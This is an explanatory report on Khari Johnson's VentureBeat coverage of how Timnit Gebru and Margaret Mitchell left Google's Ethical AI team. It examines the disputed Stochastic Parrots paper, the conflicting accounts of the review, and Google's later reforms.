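# Khari Johnson's VentureBeat reporting on the departures of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell from Google

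## What happened at Google, and what did Khari Johnson report?

On 2 December 2020 Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led Google's research group on the harms and fairness of AI systems, left the company after a dispute over a research paper. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. Eleven weeks later Google fired her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell. The disputed paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?" (the Stochastic Parrots paper), was about the risks of large language models, AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Google had built several and used one, BERT, in its search engine.

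Khari Johnson covered the departures as senior AI staff writer at VentureBeat, an American technology trade publication. He had worked there since June 2016, according to Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism that reported his later move to the magazine WIRED. He is now the first technology reporter at CalMatters, a news organisation in California. Johnson wrote as events unfolded and got answers from Gebru, members of her team and Google's press office, though the answers usually differed in length.

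### The Ethical AI team

Mitchell joined Google from Microsoft in 2016. Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog* traces the Ethical AI team to 2017, when two colleagues who wanted to make Google's AI products more ethical asked her to manage them. Alex Hanna, a researcher on the team, told Bloomberg that the group existed because Mitchell had pushed for it, not because of Google's generosity.

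Gebru was already well known when she joined as co-lead in September 2018. She and Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had created Gender Shades, a project that tested commercial facial recognition and found that it tended to work best on white men and worst on women with dark skin. She had also co-founded Black in AI, a network for researchers of African descent, and the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), which later published the Stochastic Parrots paper.

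Gebru told MIT Technology Review (2020) that the team had about twelve members by late 2020. Some were social scientists, which was unusual for Google Research. To find them, the team put out an open call and read all 300 applications by hand because it did not want recruiters to filter out certain groups of people. It interviewed ten candidates on site and hired two.

The best-known product of this work is the model card, which Mitchell, Gebru, Deborah Raji and others proposed in a 2019 paper. A model card is a standard summary of how an AI model performs on benchmark tests, which developers can read before deciding whether to use the model. Gebru had earlier proposed something similar for training data, called datasheets for datasets, while at Microsoft. Google's cloud division began issuing model cards for some of its own AI in 2019, and in the summer of 2020 the company released a toolkit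 for outside developers to write theirs. The team also published a framework for internal algorithm audits, in which a company examines its own systems.

Gebru and Mitchell reported to Samy Bengio, a research manager whom the team saw as an ally. Bengio reported to Megan Kacholia, a vice president in Google Research. Kacholia's superiors included Jeff Dean, Google's AI chief, who oversaw more than 3,000 employees, and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive.

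### From December 2020 to April 2021

In November 2020 Kacholia told Gebru to withdraw the Stochastic Parrots paper or take the Google authors' names off it. The events that followed took place over a little more than four months.

- 1 December 2020: Gebru emailed an internal mailing list, Google Brain Women and Allies, to complain about the handling of the paper and the lack of progress on diversity.
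- 2 December: Kacholia wrote that Google accepted Gebru's resignation with immediate effect. Gebru told Bloomberg that she was driving across the country at the time and first heard of it in a text message from one of her own staff.
- 3 December: Dean defended the decision in an email to research staff. Google Walkout for Real Change, an employee group formed in 2018, published an open letter in support of Gebru, and VentureBeat described the contents of the disputed paper from a leaked draft.
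- 7 December: The employee group published a rebuttal of Dean's account, while VentureBeat (2020) reported that some academics were refusing to review Google's papers.
- 9 December: Pichai sent a memo to the whole company, which, according to Axios' *Google CEO's memo on AI expert's ouster draws fire* (2020), inflamed tensions further. Gebru answered it the same day in an interview with VentureBeat.
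- 16 December: Members of Congress, among them Senators Cory Booker and Elizabeth Warren, wrote to Pichai with questions. Members of the Ethical AI team sent him demands of their own.
- About 19 January 2021: Mitchell lost access to Google's corporate network, as Fortune (2021) reported from a tweet by Gebru.
- 18 February: Google announced a new centre for responsible AI under Marian Croak, a vice president, whom Hejazi Moghadam (2021), in *Marian Croak’s vision for responsible AI at Google*, interviewed for the company's blog. The Ethical AI team became one of ten teams under her.
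- 19 February: Google told staff that it had finished its inquiry into Gebru's exit. Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021) reported Mitchell's firing on the same day.
- 2 March: The organisers of FAccT confirmed that they had suspended Google's sponsorship.
- 8 March: Google Walkout for Real Change asked lawmakers to protect AI researchers who act as whistleblowers. The Stochastic Parrots paper appeared at FAccT that month.
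- 6 April: Bengio resigned, with 28 April as his last day. Grant, Eidelson and Bass (2021), in *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group*, noted that his farewell email mentioned neither Gebru nor Mitchell.

The open letter of 3 December was also a petition, and the growth in its signatures is the best measure of how far the protest spread inside Google.

| Date in December 2020 | Google employees | Outside supporters | Source |
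|---|---|---|---|
| 3 December | more than 230 | more than 200 | VentureBeat |
| 4 December, morning | nearly 800 | more than 1,100 | VentureBeat |
| 7 December | 1,600 | more than 2,600 | VentureBeat |
| 9 December | more than 2,000 | more than 3,700 | VentureBeat |
| 15 December | more than 2,600 | 4,300 | MIT Technology Review |

Kahn (2020), in *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher*, put the letter's total on the morning of 4 December at just over 1,400 signatures, nearly 600 of them from Google, whereas Johnson's figures for that morning add up to about 1,900. The letter was gaining several hundred names a day, so the two reporters may have checked it at different hours. In February 2021 Johnson was still writing that more than 2,000 employees had signed, which was true but well below the December total.

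### Johnson's articles

Johnson shared the AI beat with Kyle Wiggers, who wrote some of VentureBeat's coverage of the affair, including the newsletter "In firing Timnit Gebru, Google puts commercial interests ahead of ethics". Johnson's own coverage began on 3 December with a report that he updated three times that day. The first version relied on Gebru's statement that Google had fired her over an email. Johnson had added a summary of that email by late morning, but the report gave only Gebru's side until he added Dean's reply at 1:45 p.m.

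His second story that day, *AI ethics pioneer's exit from Google involved research into risks and inequality* (2020), drew on a leaked draft of the paper and showed outsiders the subject of the dispute three months before the paper was published. On 7 December, Johnson reported the reviewers' refusals but did not say how many there were. In the same article, he included the employees' account of how the paper had gone through PubApprove, Google's internal process for clearing research before publication. In the 9 December interview, Gebru responded to Pichai's memo and said she was unsure whether the paper was the real cause of her exit or a pretext.

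In his VentureBeat policy analysis of 16 December, Johnson turned from the dispute to possible remedies, such as whistleblower laws, unions and outside audits. He drew on experts in AI, law and technology policy, including Rumman Chowdhury, who ran an algorithm-auditing company, and Sonia Katyal, a law professor at Berkeley.

On 18 February Johnson reported on Croak's appointment for VentureBeat. In the article, members of the Ethical AI team said they had learned of their new boss from the press. A day later he reported Mitchell's firing and Google's accusations against her. Mitchell said she was "confused and hurting" and declined to comment further. In early March one of the conference's sponsorship chairs confirmed the FAccT decision and explained it in an email to VentureBeat.

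Johnson's longest later news report is his 8 March VentureBeat article on the whistleblower letter. In it, he published parts of an earlier, private letter from the Ethical AI team to Google's management and quoted anonymous sources with knowledge of the company's ethics work. In his VentureBeat newsletter at the end of that week, he compared Google with Facebook. Karen Hao of MIT Technology Review had just described how Facebook steered its responsible AI team away from misinformation.

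Johnson signed that newsletter, as he had an earlier one in VentureBeat in December. The Dissenter's *Google Employees Demand Whistleblower Protections After Retaliation Against AI Researchers* also supports his authorship of the policy analysis, crediting him by name with passages from it.

### What he obtained and what he relayed

The draft of the paper was Johnson's most valuable find. He got it from someone he described only as "a source familiar with the matter", so he could quote the paper's argument directly while Dean was criticising it in an email to staff. When the published version omitted the names of most of its Google authors, Johnson could list them from his copy. He also obtained the team's letter to management, interviews, and replies from Google's spokespeople through his own reporting.

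Johnson's evidence on whether Gebru resigned was secondhand. He took her email to the mailing list from *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, a post by the journalist Casey Newton in his newsletter, Platformer. Dean's email also came from Platformer. When Johnson asked Google for comment on the first day, a spokesperson replied with a link to Platformer's copy. Johnson did not produce the two documents that bear most directly on the question, the message in which Gebru set her conditions for staying and the one in which Kacholia ended her employment. He also repeated, with credit, Reuters' findings that Google told researchers to strike a positive tone on sensitive topics and that its lawyers had edited another paper on language models, but he did not add to them.

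Johnson had more access to Gebru's side than to Google's. Gebru gave him a long interview and later comments, and members of her team also talked to him. None of his articles contains an interview with a Google executive. He asked Dean for comment on the first day, and in March a spokesperson declined his request to speak to Croak. For Google's side, the articles therefore rely on written statements and leaked emails, which are quoted accurately but left little room for follow-up questions. When he did press for details, for example about what Google had done to meet the employees' demands, the spokesperson gave none.

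Johnson made one substantive error. His story on the leaked draft at first named Emily Denton, a Google colleague of Gebru's, as a coauthor instead of Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and one of the paper's two lead authors. This made the paper look more like an internal Google project than it was. VentureBeat posted a correction at 8:23 a.m. on 4 December, the morning after publication. Several articles also contain a smaller, uncorrected error. They refer to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that filed a complaint against Google on the day of Gebru's exit, as the "National Labor Review Board". Johnson is also inconsistent about when the team sent its private letter. In March he dated it to about a week after Gebru's exit, but in December he had reported the team's demands as news of the 16th, two weeks after her exit. There may have been two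 letters.

Johnson's coverage included more of his own judgement as the weeks went on. In the first report he wrote that "according to Gebru" she was fired, and in the leaked-draft story only that she no longer worked at Google. By 7 December he was writing that Google had "pushed out" Gebru, and from the interview onward he stated in his own voice that the company had fired her, although Google had not changed its account. He opened the policy analysis by calling the firing a decision that "still seems incomprehensible". He added that the people he had spoken with agreed it was a mistake, and he quoted nobody who defended Google.

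The change of wording in the news reports is the more serious lapse, because readers expect opinion in a newsletter and some of it in an analysis. It does not affect the documents Johnson quoted, but the word "fired" in his later articles is not evidence of how Gebru's employment ended. His work had also become part of the story by 8 March, when a letter from Google employees cited his December analysis in support of new whistleblower laws. He disclosed the citation when he reported on the letter.

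## What did the disputed paper say, and why did Google object?

The paper that Johnson read in draft contains no experiments. It surveys earlier findings about large language models and builds an argument on them, and Mitchell expected readers to find it boring, according to Simonite's (2021) WIRED article, *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*. In September 2020, Mitchell and Gebru learned that 40 Google employees had met to discuss the future of such models without anyone from the Ethical AI team. That month, Gebru asked Bender whether she had written anything about the ethics of the technology. Bender had not, and they decided to write about it together.

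### The argument

Researchers measure the size of language models in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. VentureBeat traced the models' rapid growth from Google's BERT, with 340 million parameters, to Microsoft's T-NLG, with 17 billion, and OpenAI's GPT-3, released in May 2020, with 175 billion. The training text also grew, from 16 gigabytes for BERT to 570 for GPT-3, according to the published version of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021).

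Much of their case is about this text. Developers took it from the web in quantities too large for anyone to check. This left what the coauthors call "documentation debt", meaning that nobody described the data at the time and there is now too much of it to describe. They recommend budgeting for documentation at the start and collecting only as much text as the budget covers. They were blunter in the draft, where they called any method that relies on datasets too large to document "inherently risky". Johnson quoted that sentence in two articles, but it does not appear in the published version.

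More text does not mean that a wider range of people is represented, either. The training data for GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, came from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Filtering can narrow the range further. One large collection leaves out every page that contains any of about 400 banned words, most of them sexual. This removes pornography, but also pages by LGBTQ people who use some of those words about themselves.

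Models then learn the biases in the remaining text. Bender and colleagues cite one study that found BERT associated phrases about disabled people with negative words, and another that found models like GPT-3 could produce abusive text from harmless prompts. The coauthors doubt that testing a finished model can catch all of these problems, because the automatic tools that score text for toxicity make errors and testers have to know beforehand which groups to test for.

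Bender and Gebru's group argued that training large language models pollutes, and that the expense keeps poorer laboratories out of the research. Their main figures come from a 2019 study by Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum, "Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP". Strubell and her coauthors estimated that developing one translation model by neural architecture search, in which a computer tries out many designs, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. An average person accounts for about 5 tonnes a year. Training BERT once emitted 1,438 pounds (about 650 kilograms), which MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* compared to a return flight between New York and San Francisco. The study also estimated that improving translation quality by just 0.1 points on the standard BLEU score cost about $150,000 in computing. Bender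 and Gebru's group added that people in the Maldives and Sudan, who suffer early from climate change, speak languages for which nobody was building comparable models.

The paper's title compares language models to parrots, and "stochastic" means governed by probability. The coauthors argue that a language model is trained only on the form of language and strings words together according to how they tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning", much as a parrot can produce a sentence without meaning anything by it. Readers supply the meaning themselves because they are used to fluent text coming from a person with intentions. They may therefore trust text for which nobody is accountable. The paper gives the example of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them".

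Researchers can make the same mistake when a model scores well on a test of language understanding. The coauthors cite experiments in which BERT and other models of its time relied on accidental cues in the test questions, and they ask whether the field has been "led down the garden path". Language models in 2026 solve research problems in mathematics and carry out long programming jobs, so the doubt about whether larger models would lead anywhere has held up poorly, however one defines "understanding". The complaint about undocumented data does not depend on how capable the models are.

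### Seven authors, four names

The draft had seven authors. Gebru, Mitchell, Ben Hutchinson, Mark Díaz and Vinodkumar Prabhakaran worked at Google, while Bender and her doctoral student Angelina McMillan-Major were at the University of Washington. The published version has four names. It gives Gebru's affiliation as Black in AI and replaces Mitchell's name with "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". According to a note at the end, seven people did the work, but "some were required by their employer to remove their names".

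Hutchinson, Díaz and Prabhakaran appear only among the people thanked for their comments, a list that also includes Bengio. Bender (2021) published the full list of authors a few months later, crediting all six collaborators in a set of lecture slides, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*.

### Two accounts of the review

Dean gave Google's account in his email of 3 December, which Platformer published. He wrote that Google requires two weeks to review a paper, but the authors shared this one a day before the conference deadline, and it was approved and submitted without waiting for reviewers' feedback. A team from several departments then reviewed it, found that it "didn't meet our bar for publication" and told the authors why.

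Employees contradicted him in their letter of 7 December. According to VentureBeat, they wrote that a subject expert and Bengio had both approved the paper, and that nearly 30 colleagues had assessed it before it entered PubApprove, Google's clearance process. Johnson dated the approval to September, but Vice reported that Gebru submitted the paper for internal review on 7 October and had approval a day later. Vice's date is more plausible because Gebru didn't raise the subject with Bender until September.

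Dean did not deny that someone had approved the paper, but he objected that the approval came before the review was done. By Google employees' count, most internal reviews took place right before a deadline and 41 percent took place after it. If that is right, Google was holding this paper to a rule it did not usually enforce.

Google's managers already knew about the paper before they objected to it. Simonite found that Gebru had told Dean about it in October, in an exchange over her annual review, and that Dean replied that he "would definitely learn from reading it". Gebru had also told the public relations and policy staff about the project before the writing began. She wrote to her colleagues that in two months they had replied only with requests for updates.

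Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper on 19 November, a week before Thanksgiving, in a video meeting that had appeared on her calendar about two and a half hours earlier. Kacholia gave her until 27 November. Bengio received a document listing the paper's faults, with instructions to read it to Gebru but not send it, and he read it to her on Thanksgiving Day. Gebru spent the rest of the holiday writing a six-page reply asking what she should change. She told MIT Technology Review that she had expected a request for edits, because public relations and policy staff had objected to the wording of earlier papers. On 30 November Kacholia replied by asking her to confirm that she had retracted the paper or taken the names off.

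Dean wrote that the authors "were given feedback" and the employees wrote that the authors got none in writing, and both could be correct. According to Simonite, Google said it kept the feedback secret because managers feared Gebru would spread it around the company. The employees' other point is harder to answer, that nobody at Google gave the authors a chance to revise even though the final version was not due at the conference for more than a month.

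Google's criticisms also changed within a week. According to Gebru's memory and her notes from the time, the document Bengio read out criticized the paper for treating topics "casually" and being too bleak, and claimed that Google had "engineered" its own language models to avoid the problems described. In his email a week later, Dean objected to missing citations. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote on Twitter that the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material but "never for the quality of the literature review".

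### "Resigned" or "fired"

On Tuesday 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In the one to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open process for future papers. If Google refused, she would leave once she had had time to make sure her team was stable. Dean similarly wrote that she wanted the identity of everyone he and Kacholia had consulted, and that otherwise she would "leave Google and work on an end date".

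Gebru did not mention resigning in the other email, which went to the Google Brain Women and Allies list. She told her colleagues to "stop writing your documents because it doesn't make a difference". She pointed out that their organisation had hired about 14% women that year while Bengio had hired 39%, although he had no incentive to do so. She described the order to retract the paper without naming Kacholia, and advised her colleagues to seek outside pressure, for instance from the Congressional Black Caucus. Dean told staff that she had urged them to stop work on "critical DEI programs" (diversity, equity and inclusion). His description was broader than what she wrote, although she was dismissive of the programmes.

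Kacholia replied the next evening that Google could not agree to the conditions and that "the end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects". She added that parts of the email to the list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

Google's claim that Gebru "resigned" has some basis. Gebru told Johnson that she had never offered to resign, but she had said she would leave if Google refused what she asked for. NPR (2020) wrote that she "threatened to resign". The Los Angeles Times article *Google AI ethicist says she was fired after challenging company on diversity*, which drew on an interview with her the day after her exit, reported that she would "plan to resign after a transition period".

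An employee who resigns normally has some say over when she leaves. Gebru had set no date and wanted to discuss one after her holiday, but Kacholia made the exit immediate and cited Gebru's conduct as a reason, though accepting a resignation requires no reason. Bengio, Gebru's manager, knew of no resignation. Vice added that California law treats a worker as fired if she announces a date for leaving and the employer dismisses her at once. That supports Gebru only by analogy, because she had not announced a date. The emails show that Gebru conditionally offered to leave later and that Google then decided to end her employment that day. "Fired" describes that decision better than "resigned" does. Gebru preferred her team's word, telling Johnson in VentureBeat that "they resignated me".

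### Was Google right about the science?

Dean said the paper discussed the environmental impact of large models but "disregarded subsequent research showing much greater efficiencies", and that it raised concerns about bias without considering recent work on reducing it. He named no studies. MIT Technology Review, which got the draft from Bender, counted 128 references and found that they included work on shrinking models and measuring their bias. The draft argued that these efforts had not been enough. Saying that the paper "ignored" such work was therefore too strong, although the coauthors may still have missed relevant studies. Bender said she was open to adding references.

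The best evidence on Google's side appeared in April 2021, a month after the conference. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez et al., 2021) recalculated the 284-tonne estimate for the architecture search and put its actual emissions at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less. Seven of the paper's nine authors worked at Google, including Dean and David So, who had led the search. Most of the gap arose because Strubell's team had wrongly assumed full-size runs, while So's team had used a small substitute task to save time and money. This alone made the energy estimate 18.7 times too high. Google's more efficient chips and data centres accounted for the rest.

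A search of this kind also serves many later models, so its emissions are not those of training a single model. The Stochastic Parrots paper blurs this distinction when it describes the 284 tonnes as the emissions of a "training procedure", so it was badly wrong about its most striking number.

| What produced the emissions | Tonnes of CO₂ equivalent | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture search, 2019 estimate | 284 | Strubell's team |
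| The same search, recalculated | 3.2 | Patterson and colleagues |
| Training T5 (Google, 11 billion parameters) | 47 | Patterson and colleagues |
| Training Switch Transformer (Google, 1.5 trillion) | 59 | Patterson and colleagues |
| Training GPT-3 (OpenAI, 175 billion) | 552 | Patterson and colleagues |

The same recalculation supports the paper's critics less than the factor of 88 suggests. Training GPT-3 emitted nearly twice the disputed 284 tonnes, about as much as three return flights of a full passenger jet between San Francisco and New York. (Strubell, whom the Google team consulted, had suggested adding the large models to the analysis.) The recalculation does count against Bender and Gebru's statement that "environmental impact scales with model size". Switch Transformer has over eight times as many parameters as GPT-3 but activates only a small fraction of them for each word,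 and training it took about a seventh of the energy, so Dean was right that efficient designs existed. Patterson estimated that training Google's four large models used less than 0.005% of the energy the company consumed in 2019.

None of this could have justified withdrawing the paper in November 2020, when the corrected figure had not been published. The details needed to calculate it were inside Google, and its reviewers could have sent them to the authors in a paragraph. Patterson and colleagues blamed the error on the lack of published data and endorsed the call for researchers to report their energy use. They also agreed that the expense of training shuts many researchers out, and wrote that Bender and Gebru "raise several legitimate issues".

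Only one of the paper's eight sections is about energy. Dean brought it up so often that colleagues joked about carving "I have an objection to Parrots section three" on his tombstone, Simonite reports. The paper's arguments about undocumented data, bias and readers who mistake fluency for meaning don't depend on how much electricity training uses. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper.

### Other explanations

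If a revision could have answered the scientific objection, Google may have had other reasons to object, the obvious one being money. Kahn (2020), in *Google's ouster of a top A.I. researcher may have come down to this*, pointed out that BERT ran best on Google's own processors, which only its cloud customers could rent, so Google profited when others adopted the model. A Google employee told Simonite that resistance to research grew "the closer the research started getting to search and ads".

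But commercial interest does not fully explain Google's objection. Kahn noted that OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, then the company's only commercial product, had a substantial section on bias and environmental harm. Some people at Google instead suspected a turf war, in which groups closer to the product teams felt that the Ethical AI team was intruding. Gebru had also spent two years challenging her managers over the treatment of women and Black employees, and in one dispute over a colleague accused of harassment, her lawyers had warned the company about its legal duties.

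Gebru did not claim to know which of these mattered most. When Johnson asked her how much the paper's contents explained Google's reaction, she said they might have had something to do with it, but also said, "Maybe the paper was an excuse and they were looking for a reason." She added that Google might be sensitive about the subject because it used BERT in search.

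## How did Google respond, and what became of its promises?

### Pichai's memo

On 9 December 2020, a week after Gebru's exit, Pichai wrote to all staff that he had heard the reaction "loud and clear" and knew that some of them now doubted whether they belonged at the company. "I want to say how sorry I am for that," he wrote, accepting responsibility for restoring their trust. Axios obtained the memo. The Hill's *Google CEO says company will review disputed dismissal of top AI researcher* reports that Google confirmed it was authentic.

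Pichai apologised for the doubts, not for ending Gebru's employment. Johnson blurred this in the introduction to his VentureBeat interview with Gebru, where he wrote that Pichai was sorry "about the way the company fired" her. The Associated Press was more exact in *Google CEO Says Company Will Review Abrupt Exit Of AI Scholar*, carried by CBS News, noting that Pichai called the exit neither a firing nor a resignation, though he asked how Google could have "led a more respectful process".

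Pichai also promised a review that would consider "everything from de-escalation strategies to new processes we can put in place". People usually talk about de-escalation when somebody is angry or dangerous, and Gebru took the phrase to be about her. She called the memo "dehumanizing" and told Johnson that it made her sound like an angry Black woman. She said that managers ignore your emails and documents and then talk about you as someone "who needs to be contained". Pichai did not say who had escalated. He may have been thinking of Kacholia, who had responded to Gebru's conditional offer to leave by ending her employment at once, but staff had no way to tell.

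Gebru had no faith in the review either, and thought Google had announced it only because the outcry was so large. On Twitter she complained that the memo contained "no plans for accountability". Ifeoma Ozoma, who had raised her own complaints at Pinterest, told Axios that the company had sent its staff an almost identical memo after she left. She also objected to journalists, including those at Axios, presenting Pichai's memo as an olive branch.

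### The unpublished inquiry

Google's legal team carried out the review with outside counsel, a spokesperson told VentureBeat. The employees' open letter had asked for a public investigation. Instead, Google announced on 19 February 2021 that the inquiry was over and declined to say what the inquiry had found, according to Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021). When Johnson asked again later, a spokesperson would not share details but confirmed that outside counsel had investigated.

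Google therefore never told the public whether its investigators thought Gebru had resigned or whether they faulted any manager. Kacholia did lose oversight of the Ethical AI team that week, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune. Bloomberg's source, a person familiar with the situation, gave no reason for the change.

Gebru said Google now planned to do "some of the things I presumably got fired asking for", The Hill's *Google AI head apologizes for dismissal of top researcher* reported. She had a point, since one of her conditions for staying had been a clearer process for reviewing papers, and Google's list of reforms included changes to that process.

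### Mitchell's suspension and firing

During the inquiry, Mitchell criticised Google in public and in private. She wrote a document arguing that racism and sexism were behind Gebru's exit and pinned a link to it on Twitter. In an email to the company, she called the firing "forever after a really, really, really terrible decision". According to Johnson, she sent the email shortly before Google began investigating her.

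Mitchell lost access to her corporate account on 19 January 2021. Google told Johnson, for his VentureBeat article on the suspension, that its security systems lock accounts automatically. It said they had detected the day before that an account had "exfiltrated thousands of files" and shared them with several accounts outside the company. Earlier on the 19th, Mitchell had mocked Pichai on Twitter for planning to meet leaders of historically Black colleges, suggesting the meeting was tokenism. If Google was telling the truth about when it detected the transfer, that tweet did not trigger the lock.

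Axios' *Scoop* (2021) reported, citing a single unnamed source, that Mitchell had been using automated scripts to search her messages for examples of discrimination against Gebru. Kahn (2021), in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*, attributed much the same account to Mitchell herself, though without quoting her. In January Axios wrote that she had searched "her messages", but in February it described a search of "corporate correspondence", which could mean a much wider search.

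Google fired Mitchell on 19 February, a month after the lockout (most reports say five weeks). In a statement, the company cited several violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including "the exfiltration of confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees". Mitchell announced the news on Twitter with the words "I'm fired". In tweets from that day that The National reproduced, she wrote that Gebru's firing had started "a domino effect of trauma" for her team and that Google was punishing the team for it. She also wrote that she had tried "to raise concerns about race and gender inequity", according to a Reuters report in BusinessLIVE, *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021).

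Nobody disputes that Google locked Mitchell out, investigated her and fired her. Google is the only source for the number of files, their contents and the outside accounts that received them, and its statements named no document or recipient. The claim that Mitchell was collecting evidence of discrimination comes from Axios's source and Mitchell herself. The two versions could both be true, since Mitchell could have broken a security rule for a good reason, and messages about how managers treated Gebru could easily contain other employees' private data.

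Whether the firing was retaliation is harder to settle. The Alphabet Workers Union, which employees of Google and its parent company had formed that January, said it was "concerned" that Google was punishing Mitchell for speaking up and for defending Gebru. But the union was supporting one of its own members and had not examined the files. It told Johnson that its objection held "regardless of the outcome of the company's investigation". Hanna, the Ethical AI researcher, accused Google of a double standard, alluding to former executives accused of sexual misconduct. Neither side offered the better comparison, which would be with another manager who had copied files to outside accounts but had not criticised the company.

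### The measures of February 2021

Google announced its reforms over two days. On 18 February it put ten teams under Marian Croak, including the Ethical AI team and groups working on technology for disabled people. A spokesperson later told Johnson that she would oversee about 100 researchers. Croak was one of Google's few Black vice presidents and had done pioneering work on internet telephony, but Axios noted that none of her research was directly about AI ethics. A few days after Gebru's exit, she had moderated a meeting about the dispute at which Dean and Kacholia faced researchers and members of the Black Googlers Network.

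The new structure went against the Ethical AI team's request to keep Bengio as its manager. Fortune (2021) reported when he resigned in April that the change had reduced his responsibilities. Croak would report to Dean, who had publicly defended Gebru's exit. Dean told staff that he was not trying to "punish anyone" with the reorganisation, and one of Johnson's sources said that Google had discussed uniting its fairness teams before Gebru left.

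Croak introduced herself in a six-minute video on Google's blog. She said there was "quite a lot of conflict" in the field over whose definitions of fairness and safety to use, and that she would like people to talk "in a more diplomatic way". In his VentureBeat article on the appointment, Johnson took this as a call for a more conciliatory tone about the harms of AI. His reading goes a little beyond her words, because she was talking about researchers who disagree over definitions. Still, it was an awkward thing to say to a team whose leader had just objected to "de-escalation". Johnson also noted that Croak mentioned self-driving cars and medical diagnosis as possible areas of work, but not large language models, and that neither the video nor the blog post named Gebru or Mitchell. Gebru told him that she had admired Croak and confided in her, and that it was "incredibly hurtful" to see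 her lend legitimacy to what Dean and his subordinates had done.

The next day Dean sent research staff a memo with the rest of the measures. Google would:

- judge executives at vice-president level and above partly on diversity and inclusion;
- have human resources (HR) specialists review "sensitive" employee exits;
- more than double the staff who work on retaining employees;
- streamline the process for publishing research.

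Accounts differ on how the first of these would affect executives who fell short. Axios reported that Google would tie pay to diversity goals, whereas VentureBeat and a CNN report in SouthGATV's *Google rethinks how it handles 'sensitive' employee exits* referred to performance evaluations. Both may be right if the evaluations affect pay. Johnson had asked Gebru about linking pay to diversity in December. She favoured tying "something real" to results but worried that a written policy would provoke a backlash from white supremacist groups.

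In the same memo, Dean wrote that Google "could have and should have handled this situation with more sensitivity" and that he was sorry. He also regretted that Gebru's exit had led some women and Black employees to question their place at the company. Like Pichai, he did not apologise to Gebru directly. Google fired Mitchell a few hours later.

Dean and his colleagues also met with research staff that Friday. Dean took "some amount of responsibility" for the loss of trust and said the Ethical AI team felt "sort of aggrieved". Croak asked staff to hold her "fully responsible" for turning the situation around. Reuters heard a recording of the meeting, so outsiders know more about the plans for paper review than Google announced.

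The plans concerned an extra review that Google had introduced in 2020 for research on "sensitive topics". *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020), a Reuters report in Insurance Journal, lists topics that include bias in Google's own services, the oil industry, China, religion, self-driving vehicles and systems that recommend content. Dean admitted at the meeting that the review "is and was confusing". He had asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the rules. Maggie Johnson, the research unit's chief operating officer, said teams were trying out a questionnaire to assess each project's risk. She said Google would introduce it everywhere by the end of June, and most papers would need no further vetting. She also said a consulting firm would assess racial equity in the AI organisation.

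A questionnaire could show researchers which papers would face a second review, but it would not stop a reviewer from softening their conclusions. On 8 February the Google researcher Nicholas Carlini had written to hundreds of colleagues about a paper showing that language models can leak their training data. He said company lawyers had made the authors change "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and delete references to Google's technology. Google replied that the lawyers had corrected inaccurate legal terms and were not trying to control the tone. That might explain why they also removed a word like "breach", but "dangers", which appears in the title of the Stochastic Parrots paper, is not a legal term.

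Dean still objected to that paper. He said at the meeting that he wanted research on how technology harms the environment, but not with data "off by close to a factor of a hundred". He was evidently referring to the error that Google's researchers documented publicly two months later.

### What Google told Johnson

Google's spokespeople told Johnson more about what the company had done than about why. When he asked in January whether Mitchell was still an employee, they sent him the statement about her locked account that Axios also received. It called her "the employee" but did not otherwise answer his question. On 18 February he sent questions about reforms to internal practices and the issues employees had raised, and his article reports no reply. The next day a spokesperson told him about the outside counsel and the new role for HR, but not about any steps to meet the employees' demands.

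By 8 March, when VentureBeat published his article on the whistleblower letter, Johnson had the figure of 100 researchers and little else. He did not get his interview with Croak. Google had told him by email that the diversity changes reflected the needs of the organisation and were not a response to any particular team. That is hard to reconcile with Dean's memo, in which the changes appear alongside an apology for how Google handled Gebru's exit. The denial may be literally true, because the new evaluations applied to executives across Google, but Gebru's exit clearly prompted them.

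Google also refused requests from other journalists. It declined to comment to Reuters on the staff meeting, and Dean turned down an interview with Bloomberg. Croak did speak publicly that May, at a Wall Street Journal event. Google seems to have kept its executives away from detailed questions in general, rather than singling out Johnson because he sympathised with Gebru.

### What remains of the commitments

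| Commitment in 2021 | Latest known position | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Judge vice presidents partly on diversity | Google began doing so in 2021, then dropped its diversity hiring goals in February 2025 | Carrier Management (2025) |
| Clearer review of papers by mid-2021 | In June 2022 Google would not say whether anything had changed | Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022) |
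| One responsible AI group under Croak | Google moved its responsible AI researchers to Google DeepMind in 2024 | Pichai, in *Building for our AI future* |
| HR review of sensitive exits, more retention staff | Unknown | |

Google kept its promise on executive evaluations at first. A Reuters report in Carrier Management confirms that they began in 2021 and links them to Gebru's exit. The older hiring goals dated from 2020, when Pichai set a target of 30 percent more leaders from underrepresented groups by 2025. At the time, about 96 percent of Google's leaders in the United States were white or Asian. Google's chief diversity officer said in 2024 that the company had reached 60 percent of its five-year goals.

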